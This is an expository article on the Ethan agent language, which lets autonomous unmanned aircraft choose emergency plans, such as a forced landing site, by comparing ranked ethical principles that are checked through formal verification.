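# Ranked ethical principles in emergency decisions by unmanned aircraft

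## What a forced landing asks of an aircraft with no pilot

Unmanned aircraft have no pilot on board. A person on the ground steers some of them from take-off to landing, but those discussed here carry software that makes the high-level decisions itself, such as where to fly, when to turn back and where to land. If every option in an emergency risks some harm, the software has to choose which harm to risk. Between 2013 and 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, computer scientists who began the work at the University of Liverpool, built a program that makes this choice by ranking ethical principles. They also used mathematical methods to check that the program follows its ranking.

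One of their test cases is a forced landing for want of fuel. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe an aircraft that receives a "fuel low" alert, tries to land and finds no safe site within reach. Three places remain:

- a field with overhead power lines, where the aircraft may damage the lines, hit objects on the ground and damage itself;
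- a field with people in it, where it may hit someone;
- an empty public road, where there is nobody to hit but the landing may damage critical infrastructure.

Staying in the air only postpones the choice until the fuel runs out. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) returns to the case and adds an empty field to the landing options. Landing there harms nothing, so there is no dilemma if the aircraft can reach the field.

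Most people would probably pick the road, and so does the prototype. It is harder to write down beforehand why the road is better, in a form that a machine can also apply to unforeseen landings.

### Why the rules of flight leave the choice open

Pilots already have a traffic code, called the Rules of the Air. The international version is an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, and the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, publishes a national version. The British text is about 15,000 words long, according to *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011). Much of it is unsurprising. For example, two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right, pilots near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, and nobody may taxi without permission.

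*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) quotes a rule that no aircraft may fly "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure" without written permission. In the low-fuel case, all three landings risk breaking this rule, so it counts equally against each of them. Because the rule sets the same distance for people and structures, it also doesn't help an aircraft choose between landing near a person and landing near a structure.

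The rules can also conflict. If an aircraft near an aerodrome needs to change heading just as another approaches head-on, one rule requires a left turn and the other a right. Sometimes the safe course is to break a rule. Webster and colleagues imagine an oncoming aircraft that drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Its left is the other pilot's right, so a pilot who obeyed the head-on rule would steer into its path, and a sensible pilot would turn left instead. Pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship, and the law gives them some room for it in an emergency.

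Nobody proves in advance that a human pilot has this judgement. The manufacturer of a manned aircraft has to show that the machine is safe, but may assume that a qualified crew will fly it. According to Dennis and colleagues, this includes assuming that the pilot does not intend to commit murder with the aircraft and will disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to preserve human life. They think society has to trust pilots in this way because human behaviour is too opaque to determine beforehand.

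There is no basis for trusting software to make a pilot's decisions, and existing certification was not designed to provide one. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) describes strict requirements for equipment, under which a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But certification gives a regulator little information about decisions pilots used to make, because manned aviation has never certified those decisions. An aircraft whose equipment works perfectly can still land among people. However, engineers can examine software in a way they cannot examine a pilot, so a regulator can reasonably ask for evidence of how it will make decisions.

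When Patchett and colleagues wrote, the international aviation authorities did not foresee fully autonomous operation, and the 2014 study by Webster and colleagues assumes a remote pilot who can take over at any point. A remote pilot makes it less likely that the software would face such a choice alone, but it could still happen. A pilot far away may be slow to understand what is wrong, and Patchett and colleagues observe that once the radio link fails, the software on board has to make the crucial decisions.

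### The agent above the autopilot

Flying an aircraft requires both adjusting the engines and control surfaces many times a second to hold a course and deciding what that course should be. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) recommend building separate parts for these two tasks, in a design called a hybrid architecture. The hardware is at the bottom. Above it is continuous control, essentially an autopilot, which can fly to a given destination. At the top is an agent, a program that makes decisions when the destination changes, a fault occurs or something unexpected happens.

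The agent works with simplified information rather than raw measurements. A sensor may register another aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots, but the agent may receive only whether "safe separation from aircraft" is true or false. The agent's instructions are just as simple. It issues one such as "turn to heading 0", and the control system works out how to move the aircraft until it reaches that heading. Separating decisions from continuous control also makes the software easier to check, because an agent on its own has a finite set of choices. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that verification works poorly for designs that combine the two in one model once the decisions become complex.

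The agents in this work follow the BDI model, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. These terms are metaphors that let a programmer write down, and an inspector read, the reasons for a decision. In programming languages built on this model, desires appear as goals, and the programmer also supplies plans, which are courses of action with the conditions under which each applies.

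A plan has three parts, a trigger, a guard and a body. Here is one from the 2013 prototype, for an aircraft that meets another head-on:

```
+das(intruder, headOn) : {B flightPhase(cruise)} <-
    -flightPhase(cruise),
    +flightPhase(eAvoid),
    +!avoid_collision;
```

The trigger, before the colon, is a new belief from the detect-and-avoid sensor ("das") that an intruder is approaching head-on. The guard, in curly brackets, is a condition on what the agent already believes (B), here that the aircraft is cruising. The body, after the arrow, lists what to do. A minus sign deletes a belief, a plus sign adds one, and an exclamation mark denotes a goal. So when an intruder appears head-on and the aircraft is cruising, the agent drops the belief that the aircraft is cruising, records that it is now in the emergency-avoidance phase, and adopts the goal of avoiding a collision.

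That new goal triggers another plan, which requests a right-turning route from the route-finding software, has the control system follow it, and waits briefly to see whether the danger passes. This implements the head-on rule in code. If the aircraft had been taxiing when the intruder appeared, the guard would have failed and the plan would not have applied.

### Trying every case

A programmer can test an agent like this in simulation, but a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a modelled system to see whether a stated property always holds. If the checker finds a run that breaks the property, it returns that run as a counterexample.

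In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis explains the idea with a toy agent that has two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Each of the two beliefs can be present or absent, so there are four cases.

| What the agent believes | Rules that apply | Does the property hold? |
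|---|---|---|
| no obstacle, no path | none | yes, since it believes in no obstacle |
| obstacle, no path | stop | yes |
| no obstacle, path | follow | yes, since it believes in no obstacle |
| obstacle and path | stop, follow | only if stopping takes precedence |

The last row is where a hurried programmer slips up. Each rule is sensible alone, and the trouble comes only when both apply at once. Webster and colleagues planted a mistake of just this kind in their 2011 aircraft agent. Avoiding a collision should take priority over ordinary navigation, and they removed the priority. The altered aircraft would begin a right turn to avoid an oncoming object and then swing left, because it was near an aerodrome and also had a heading to correct. The model checker caught the fault when they ran it on the head-on rule, which they had written as

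□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The box means "at every future moment", B again means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "implies". The formula means that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes its direction is to the right.

Both halves of the formula deliberately concern beliefs. No model of the real world is exact, so Fisher and colleagues verify what the agent chooses given its beliefs, and leave the accuracy of those beliefs to other methods. Their checker gives the agent every combination of incoming perceptions, however unlikely. If a sensor misses an obstacle and the toy agent rolls into it, the property in the table still holds.

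Exhaustive search takes a lot of computation because n yes-or-no beliefs have 2ⁿ combinations, and the combination can change at every step of a run. Twenty beliefs already give more than a million combinations. Checking time also depends on the method. Some checkers work on a simplified description of the system, and Webster and colleagues needed only milliseconds to check a rule that way. Checking a property of the agent program itself took them minutes or hours, but the result applied directly to the code that would run, so they didn't have to worry about errors from a mismatch between the code and a separate model.

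### From traffic rules to ethical ones

The project started with the 2011 study, in which Webster and colleagues wrote an aircraft agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language designed for verification. They checked the agent against three Rules of the Air: the head-on rule, the left-turn rule near aerodromes and the rule on permission to taxi. They chose these partly because they were clear, while much of the rulebook is not. Some rules depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention, which are hard to express in logic.

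The group then gave the agent some airmanship, so that it would turn left if the oncoming aircraft showed signs of turning left too. The original formula no longer fitted, because the improved agent sometimes correctly turned left. The group replaced it with separate properties for an oncoming aircraft that intends to go right, that intends to go left, or whose intention is unknown, and the agent satisfied all of them. A forced landing raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If software may depart from a rule for a good reason, somebody has to state beforehand which reasons are good, or there is nothing to check the software against. By 2014 the group had a list of 23 properties, 15 of them from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does that the written rules leave out.

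The 2013 prototype added ethics to airmanship by extending Gwendolen into a new language, Ethan, whose agents carry a set of ethical principles ranked by gravity. Its three test emergencies, developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a licensed private pilot, were brake failure on the runway, an intruder that keeps matching the aircraft's evasive turns, and the low-fuel landing. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), published that March in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, gives the full account. It presents a theory of ethical plan selection and an agent that applies it, and reports a formal check that the agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

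This work is restricted in two ways. First, it covers only civilian flight. Military work had begun earlier. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first implemented system of machine ethics, a "governor" for autonomous weapons that vetoes a use of lethal force if it breaks the laws of war or the rules of engagement. A veto works when holding fire is possible, but it would be of little use to an aircraft that is running out of fuel and has to come down somewhere. The Liverpool design therefore compares bad options instead of simply forbidding them. Because the work covers only civilian flight, its designers also don't have to decide whom an aircraft may harm on purpose.

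The other restriction is that the agent chooses among plans but not the principles it uses to judge them. People choose and rank those principles before take-off, and the program cannot revise them. Dennis and Fisher (2024) use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between a system that reasons explicitly about right and wrong and a full moral agent, which can also decide for itself what counts as right and wrong. They place systems like this one in the first group and conclude that the developer or deployer must ensure that the reasoning is ethical.

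## When the aircraft turns to its ethical ordering

For most of a flight, the agent follows the ordinary plans its programmers wrote, such as turning right in a head-on encounter. It consults its ranked principles only when it has no ordinary plan left to use. Dennis and colleagues assume that the ordinary plans are "ethical by default" and that somebody has already verified that they comply with the Rules of the Air. In lectures, Dennis presents the design under the heading "Ethical Reasoning as a Fall Back".

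Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, prefer, where possible, machines that behave well by design, without weighing right and wrong as they run, because developers can evaluate such a machine's choices while building it. Explicit ethical reasoning is a fallback for surroundings too unpredictable or complex for that. The aircraft agent relies on its design in normal operation and reasons explicitly in an emergency, when it may need plans that nobody wrote beforehand. Software that invents plans is hard to analyse in advance, so the agent has to judge each new plan as it arrives.

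The agent turns to its ethical ranking when no ordinary plan applies, or when it has tried a plan that does apply but doesn't seem to be working. The first situation arises, for example, if the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on the runway. The take-off plans all require the agent to believe that all is well, so none of them applies any more.

### Ethan's decision cycle

An agent written in the older language, Gwendolen, runs in a short loop. It checks its sensors and messages for new beliefs, turns to one of its current intentions and carries out the next step. If that step is a new goal, the agent looks for plans whose trigger and guard fit, and selects one. Gwendolen keeps no record of which plans the agent has already tried for a goal. Ethan adds that record and a way to get new plans:

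1. When the agent selects a plan, it stores the plan's identifier, with the particular values that made the plan fit the situation, and links this record to the goal.
2. When it next needs a plan for the same goal, it excludes any that it has already used once for that goal, even if the guard still holds.
3. If no plans remain, it sends the goal to a separate planner, along with the ethical principles that matter in the current context, such as a phase of flight.
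4. The planner returns new plans. Each has an annotation, a list of the principles that the plan risks violating.
5. The agent compares the annotations using its ethical policy, which consists of the principles and their order of gravity, and selects the plan with the least bad violations.
6. It carries out the plan step by step, checking its sensors as it goes. If the plan fails, the agent excludes it too and selects from those left.

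Excluding a plan after a single attempt is crude. A second right turn might succeed if the other aircraft has changed course since the first, but the agent cannot try it again for that goal. Without the exclusion, though, the agent could keep repeating a plan that had no chance of working.

Dennis and colleagues decided against having the planner compare the plans and return only the best one, because the agent would have to send it the whole ethical policy, which they prefer to keep private. They give no example of the harm, but an outside company that ran the planner and knew the order could word its annotations to steer aircraft towards the plans it favoured. Withholding the order also keeps the choice inside the agent, where a model checker can examine it. The agent still depends on the planner to propose good plans and annotate them correctly.

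The prototype had no general planner. For each emergency, its programmers wrote a stand-in that returned a fixed set of plans with fixed annotations. They suggest that a real system could use a route planner to generate alternatives, but they did not set out to build one. Their scenarios therefore test how the agent chooses among options, not whether software could find them in time.

### An intruder that matches every turn

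The second of the three test emergencies takes the agent through the whole cycle. An unmanned aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when another aircraft approaches head-on. The other pilot may be malicious or just badly trained. The agent follows its ordinary plan and turns right. It will consider its goal of avoiding a collision achieved once it no longer believes an intruder is approaching head-on.

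The intruder keeps approaching. The agent's own plans all obey the Rules of the Air, so they would only turn the unmanned aircraft right again, which the agent has already tried. The agent therefore contacts the planner, which returns three plans. In the ethical ordering, a higher rank means a worse violation.

| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | breaking the turn-right rule | 2 |
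| Return to base | colliding with an aircraft | 4 |
| Make an emergency landing | breaking the 500-foot rule, hitting objects on the ground, colliding with an aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

Turning left breaks a traffic rule, but both of the other plans risk a collision with an aircraft, so the agent turns left. The intruder matches the turn. The left turn is now excluded, and both remaining plans risk a violation of rank 4. The emergency landing also risks two other violations, so the agent returns to base. This time the intruder disappears from the sensor, and the agent achieves its goal.

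The agent breaks the head-on rule only after obeying it has failed, roughly as a sensible pilot would. However, this result depends heavily on the annotations. The left turn's annotation does not include colliding with an aircraft, although an intruder is straight ahead. If it did, the left turn would risk violating principles at ranks 2 and 4, and the agent would return to base first.

Waiting for a lawful plan to fail also takes time. Two aircraft flying head-on at 160 knots each approach each other at about 540 feet per second. If the agent waited ten seconds before abandoning the right turn, the aircraft would be about a mile closer together when it requested another plan.

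### Principles that can give way

Ethan can choose the left turn because its principles are soft constraints, which it may violate when every alternative is worse. The head-on rule therefore needs no exception for intruders that match each turn. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a more recent system that takes the same approach to ranked ethical properties. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. A truthful answer would endanger a life (priority 100), while a lie would violate truthfulness (priority 50). The system prefers the lie but still reports it as a violation. Ethan's principles likewise all remain in force, including those that the chosen plan violates.

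Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons uses rules that cannot be outweighed. As Dennis and Fisher describe it in their 2018 survey, the governor is a separate module that intercepts any proposal to use lethal force. It gathers evidence, puts it into logical form, and checks it against prohibitions and obligations. The governor vetoes any attack that would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled. If the proposal passes, the governor compares options to find the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery, which counts as protected cultural property.

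Dennis and colleagues connect this approach with an argument by Matteo Turilli, who has written on the design of ethical software. A person can choose to break a rule and face the punishment, but the threat of punishment has no effect on a machine. On this view, an ethical rule for a machine has to block the forbidden action before it happens.

A veto is less useful to an aircraft that has to land. In the low-fuel emergency, landing at any of the three sites risks breaking the 500-foot rule, so a governor that treated the rule as absolute would veto them all. The aircraft would still come down, but somewhere nobody had chosen. Arkin's design allows a governor to trigger new proposals, but that doesn't help if every proposal breaks a rule.

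Other systems with absolute rules have the same difficulty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) discusses a framework that looks for the most rewarding course of action that satisfies a moral principle, but sometimes finds none. The paper's own method returns the best course available, even if that course is open to moral objection.

An absolute rule can even block a good option. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was meant to evacuate people from a fire at night, which required turning on the lights so they could see their way out. The programmers had given people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use resources. They had also given the home a version of the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Having the lights on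 counted as a slightly bad effect and was the means of getting people out, so the rules forbade it and the home did not evacuate anyone. A system that ranked wasted electricity far below danger to people would have turned on the lights.

Drechsler and Plump combine the two approaches. Their hard rules exclude an action only if some alternative breaks no hard rule. If every action breaks one, the system reports this, and their code's comparison procedure can still rank the actions by their other violations. An aircraft could therefore pick a landing site even when none was acceptable, and alert its operator to that fact.

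Soft constraints also carry a risk, because they let Ethan choose any plan, however bad. If every plan from the planner endangered people, the agent would still carry one out. This is reasonable when the aircraft has to land somewhere, but it would be wrong if the goal were to deliver a parcel and the aircraft could give up. Ethan's cycle doesn't check whether a goal is worth the harm, so the planner has to include abandoning the goal among its plans. The brake-failure scenario depends on something like this. The agent's goal is to complete its mission, and the programmers included turning off the runway as one of the plans for achieving it.

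### When an ordinary plan seems to be working

The assumption that ordinary plans are ethical matters most when those plans succeed. In Ethan, a plan fails if it does not achieve its goal, so a plan that achieves its goal while putting people at unnecessary risk counts as a success, and the agent never looks for a better one.

Suppose an aircraft's engine starts running roughly, and its ordinary plan is to return to base by the direct route, which crosses a crowded town at a legal height. A slightly longer route over farmland would be better, but the agent never considers it. The direct route applies and the aircraft is making progress along it, so the agent has no reason to contact the planner. If the engine stops over the town, the agent will consult its ranking, but by then the farmland may be out of reach.

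Comparing the two routes earlier would not have helped either, unless somebody had also annotated the ordinary plan. The prototype's ordinary plans have no annotations, so they would count as violating no principles and would rank at least as high as any plan the planner could offer.

In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher assume more broadly that testing or verification has already guaranteed that normal operation has the right ethical properties. The direct route would not be a problem if this included showing that each ordinary plan is the least harmful one whenever it applies. But developers would then have to foresee the combination of a failing engine, a town and nearby farmland, and the ranking exists because they cannot foresee everything. It is much easier to verify that a plan follows the Rules of the Air, but this does not show that the plan is the least harmful one.

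An unmanned aircraft still has good reason to stick to ordinary plans in many cases. The rule that aircraft meeting head-on should each turn right works because each pilot expects the other to follow it. An unmanned aircraft that reconsidered the rule at every encounter might turn left as the other pilot turned right, and cause the collision it was trying to avoid.

Two other designs check for harm without waiting for a plan to fail. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a robot that simulates every proposed task before acting. In their experiment, a second robot stood in for a person who might walk into danger. If the simulation predicted that the person would get too close to danger under every proposed task, the first robot's planner generated three points at which to intercept the person: the earliest the robot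 could reach in time and two further along the path. Bremner and colleagues argue that a layer that only vetoes proposals is not enough, because it cannot add a rescue that nobody proposed. However, their robot stops looking for new options as soon as one proposed task keeps the person far enough from danger, so it could miss a safer one.

One of the agents in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) controls a simulated rescue vehicle on a grid where some cells are hazardous. Before each action, it compares the result with those of the other actions it could take, and switches if one of those is preferable under its norms. It can therefore avoid a hazard even when its original route would have worked. But it looks only one action ahead, so this method would be little help to an aircraft whose route crosses a town twenty miles away.

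The approach would suit the aircraft better if the ordinary plans were also annotated and the agent requested alternatives whenever its current plan risked a serious violation. The agent would then need a prediction of harm for every routine manoeuvre and would contact the planner far more often, but it could take the route over the farmland while the engine was still running.

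## How principles are ranked and plans compared

The agent chooses between the planner's plans by comparing the violations in their annotations. The ethical policy specifies how serious each violation would be. One plan may risk a single grave violation while another risks several minor ones, so the agent also needs a rule for comparing whole annotations.

### General principles and concrete ones

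The basic definitions come from the 2016 article, and Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate them. An abstract ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make the statement φ false or to let it become false. If φ is "everyone is unhurt", an aircraft could violate the principle by hitting somebody or by allowing an injury it could have prevented.

An ethical policy uses the symbol ≥ to order its principles by how serious it is to violate them. The order is total, so for any two principles, either one is worse to violate than the other or the two are equally bad. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂, so the "greatest" principles are the least serious. Every policy also includes a dummy principle, Eφ₀, which is greater than all the others and which nothing can violate. It represents doing no harm, and it allows a harmless plan, such as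 landing in an empty field, to be ranked ahead of every plan that risks a violation.

For civilian flight, Dennis and colleagues proposed a general policy of four principles. From the worst to violate to the least bad, they are:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

They offered the list as an example, to show the method at work, and did not argue for the order.

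An agent cannot apply "do not harm people" until someone tells it which events count as harm. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger a person when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. Each general principle therefore needs a concrete version for each context. Dennis and colleagues write a concrete principle as E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is an observable event that would breach a general principle in that context, and i is the rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. (Here φ is the harmful event, no longer the statement that should stay true.) A higher rank means a worse breach, so ranks run in the opposite direction to the ≥ sign. If all four general principles had one concrete version each, harming people would have rank 4 and damaging property rank 1.

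In the prototype, each phase of flight is one context. The programmers assumed that they knew every context beforehand and that the aircraft is in only one at a time, since overlapping contexts can leave two principles with no order between them. These assumptions let them write the concrete principles and their ranks directly into the agent and leave out the general list, which is a guide for the people who write policies.

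Dennis and colleagues treat a concrete principle as either at risk or not, without considering how badly a plan would violate it. A scratched wingtip and a wrecked airframe therefore each count as one violation of "do not damage own aircraft".

### An aircraft that ranks below the runway lights

These are the concrete policies for two of the prototype's emergencies, the low-fuel landing and the brake failure on the runway:

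| Rank | Low fuel | Brake failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | colliding with people | |
| 4 | damaging critical infrastructure | colliding with a manned aircraft |
| 3 | colliding with objects on the ground | colliding with people |
| 2 | breaking the 500-foot rule | colliding with airport hardware |
| 1 | damaging own aircraft | damaging own aircraft |

A rank has meaning only within its own policy. For example, rank 3 stands for an object on the ground in one policy's column and a person in the other's.

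The low-fuel policy includes one of the Rules of the Air and ranks it above damage to the aircraft. If the agent had to choose between a smooth field beside a barn, which would break the 500-foot rule, and a remote, rocky field, which would damage the landing gear, it would choose the rocky field. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes the system as one that puts ethics first and disregards the Rules of the Air in order to be ethical. That description fits the left turn in the intruder emergency but is misleading in general, because the rules are ranked like any other principle and sometimes take priority.

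Both columns also conflict with the general list, which ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. An agent following the list would damage a runway light to protect itself, whereas the concrete policies give the aircraft the lowest priority.

Dennis and colleagues call a concrete policy a "context-dependent refinement" of the general one. Refining an order normally means adding detail while keeping its existing comparisons. The brake-failure policy does this when it separates people on the runway from a manned aircraft, since both belong under "do not harm people". But it also moves the aircraft from above property to below it, which reverses an existing comparison, so the policy as a whole is not a refinement in the usual sense.

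One possible defence is that damaging critical infrastructure can indirectly harm people, so it belongs higher up the list. A severed power line can cut off a hospital, and a broken runway light may endanger the next aircraft to land. Dennis and Fisher mention that the objects on the ground near the power lines could be other aircraft. The defence is plausible for power lines, less so for one runway light at a staffed aerodrome, and hardly plausible for "objects on the ground" in general, which would include an empty shed.

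The reversal makes no difference in the two emergencies. If both policies ranked the aircraft above property, as the general order does, the agent would still land on the road in one and steer its brakeless aircraft left in the other. The reversal would matter if the only options were to ditch in a pond, which ruins the aircraft, or to come down on a stranger's greenhouse. An agent using the general order would hit the greenhouse, and one using the concrete ranks would ditch. The concrete ranks seem better here because the operator accepted the risk of flying and the greenhouse's owner did not. If so, the general order needs correcting.

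Some accounts of how principles become rules treat that sort of correction as normal. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022) derives concrete rules for machines by "specification", which it describes as more than mechanical application from the top down. When people specify a principle for a new context, they may discover that the principle needs revising. However, Dennis and Fisher still gave the four general principles in their original order in 2024.

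Ethan's designers have since acknowledged that a step is missing. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) states that Ethan relies on some external agent to supply the ranking for each context, "but no account is provided for this process". The paper's own system, Juno, uses numerical values instead of ranks and makes this step explicit. A programmer writes a default set of values, then adds, for each context, a condition that detects it and an update that lists what changes. In a simple example about household lighting, having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep, so an inspector can see at once what changes at night. Ethan has no comparable link between the general list and the concrete ranks, so an inspector cannot tell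 whether somebody decided to put the aircraft last or overlooked the conflict.

The conflict could affect behaviour if the aircraft's agent ever had to work out ranks itself. For contexts that nobody foresaw, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a place could have its own agent, which would receive the aircraft's general principles and reply with the events that breach them there. The aircraft would not share its order of gravity with this agent, just as it does not share it with the planner. It would then presumably have only the general order to rank those events by, and so it would aim for the greenhouse.

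### Duties that remain in force

Dennis and Slavkovik trace Ethan's ethics to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that no single absolute theory could settle every moral question. Ross used a set of prima facie duties, each of which binds a person unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Dennis and Slavkovik list eight: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-injury, harm prevention, beneficence, self-improvement and justice. Someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help at a road accident does the right thing, but the promise still mattered, and they may owe the friend an apology.

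Ethan's principles are soft constraints, like Ross's duties, but they are much narrower, since nearly all of them come under non-injury. They also have a fixed order, whereas Ross left it to judgement in each case which duty weighed most. Such judgement is hard to verify, but anyone can read a list of ranks before take-off.

GenEth, another system based on Ross, takes more account of the details of each case. As Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe it, GenEth scores each option on every duty, subtracts one option's scores from the other's, and looks up which option to prefer for that pattern of differences. It learns the boundaries between patterns from the judgements of professional ethicists. A large difference on one duty can therefore be weighed against a small difference on another. This makes the policy more complicated. Even a fairly simple case study with a care robot divided the possible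 comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own verdict, while Ethan's low-fuel policy consists of five principles and five numbers.

Ranked principles also resemble contrary-to-duty imperatives, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm discussed in 1963. These are obligations that apply once someone has neglected another obligation. For example, you should not break your neighbour's fence, but if you do, you should pay for it. Dennis and colleagues point out that a lower-ranked imperative of this kind takes effect only after someone violates the higher one, whereas all of Ethan's principles are in force at the same time.

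This difference could change where an aircraft lands. Suppose a programmer wrote two of the low-fuel principles as a contrary-to-duty pair: do not damage critical infrastructure, and if you do, at least avoid objects on the ground. An aircraft that destroyed a shed without damaging infrastructure would then breach no duty, because the duty to avoid objects applies only once infrastructure has been damaged. In Ethan, destroying the shed counts as a rank 3 violation whether or not infrastructure is damaged.

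### The comparison rule

To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank and counts how many principles of that rank each plan risks violating. If one plan risks violating fewer, it is the better plan, regardless of the lower ranks. If the numbers are equal, the agent moves down a rank and counts again. Two plans with equal numbers at every rank are equally ethical.

In symbols, let nᵣ(p) be the number of principles of rank r that plan p risks violating. Then plan p is more ethical than plan q when there is some rank r such that

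nᵣ(p) < nᵣ(q), and nₛ(p) = nₛ(q) for every rank s above r.

Philosophers call this kind of ordering lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where any word beginning with A comes before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Similarly, no number of violations of lower-ranked principles can outweigh a single violation of a higher-ranked one, which is open to objection. Dennis and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used a similar ordering to select plans by the ranked goals they satisfy, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had applied preference-based planning to ethics.

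The rule above corrects the published version, which has two clauses. S₁ is the set of principles that plan p₁ violates, and S₂ is the set that p₂ violates. According to the first clause, p₁ is more ethical if S₂ contains a principle that ranks higher than every principle in S₂. This can never be true, because the principle would have to rank higher than itself. The second "S₂" is almost certainly a misprint for S₁. With that correction, p₁ is more ethical if the worst violation of p₂ is graver than any violation of p₁, which is clearly the intention.

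The second clause deals with plans whose worst violations are equally serious. Plan p₁ is more ethical if it has fewer violations than p₂ at some rank i, and if for each of its violations above rank i there is "exactly one" violation in S₂ of the same rank. Taken literally, this can produce a contradiction. Suppose plan X risks two violations at rank 4, and plan Y risks one at rank 4 and one at rank 3. Y is more ethical than X because it has fewer violations at rank 4. But X has fewer at rank 3, and for each of its two rank-4 violations there is exactly one violation of that rank in Y, the same one in both cases. So X is also more ethical than Y.

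The contradiction disappears if "exactly one" means one-to-one matching, in which no two violations can be matched to the same one. X then has an unmatched rank-4 violation, and only Y is better. Under this reading, the second clause gives the right answer even when one plan is worse at the highest rank, so the misprint in the first clause is harmless. Neither problem affects the three published emergencies, because none of their plans risks two violations of the same rank.

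Because the agent counts violations within a rank, its choice between plans can depend on how finely the programmers divide their principles. The intruder policy has two principles at rank 2, one for the turn-right rule and one for the 500-foot rule, so a plan that broke both would count as two violations. If the programmers had instead written a single principle, "do not break the Rules of the Air", the same plan would count as one violation and could tie with a plan that broke only one rule. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher observe that Ethan treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as distinct, although both clearly concern safety, and that it remains unclear what makes a suitable basic unit for ethical reasoning.

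### Three places to land

The low-fuel emergency shows the rule at work. The third column lists the number of violations at each rank, from 5 down to 1.

| Landing site | What it risks, with ranks | Violations at ranks 5 to 1 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 0 1 1 1 1 | 10 |
| Field with people | people (5), 500-foot rule (2) | 1 0 0 1 0 | 7 |
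| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) | 0 1 0 1 0 | 6 |

A quick way to apply the rule to a table like this is to read each row of counts as a five-digit number and choose the plan with the smallest. This works as long as no count goes above nine. The road is chosen here because its number, 01010, is lower than 01111 for the power lines and 10010 for the people.

The agent rejects the field with people first, because it is the only site with a violation at rank 5. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, because landing on either risks damaging critical infrastructure. The agent ignores the degree of a violation, so it treats a scraped road surface the same as a severed power line, even though the severed line is worse. It prefers the road at rank 3, because only the field with power lines has objects for the aircraft to hit.

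If the road is out of reach, the agent compares the two fields and chooses the one with the power lines. Landing there risks four violations, compared with two in the other field, but none of the four is as grave as hitting a person.

A simpler method might be to add up the ranks and choose the site with the lowest total. With all three sites available, this method also picks the road, so the published emergency would not distinguish the two methods. Without the road, the totals are 10 for the power lines and 7 for the people, so the aircraft would land among the people.

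Adding ranks can give wrong results because it treats them as amounts of harm, when they show only that rank 5 is worse than rank 4, not how much worse. Addition would work if each rank had a weight greater than all the lower weights combined. Doubling the weight at each rank is enough here because this policy has only one principle per rank. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for ranks 1 to 5, the power lines total 15, the people 18 and the road 10, which agrees with the comparison rule. A policy with several principles at the same rank would need weights that rise faster.

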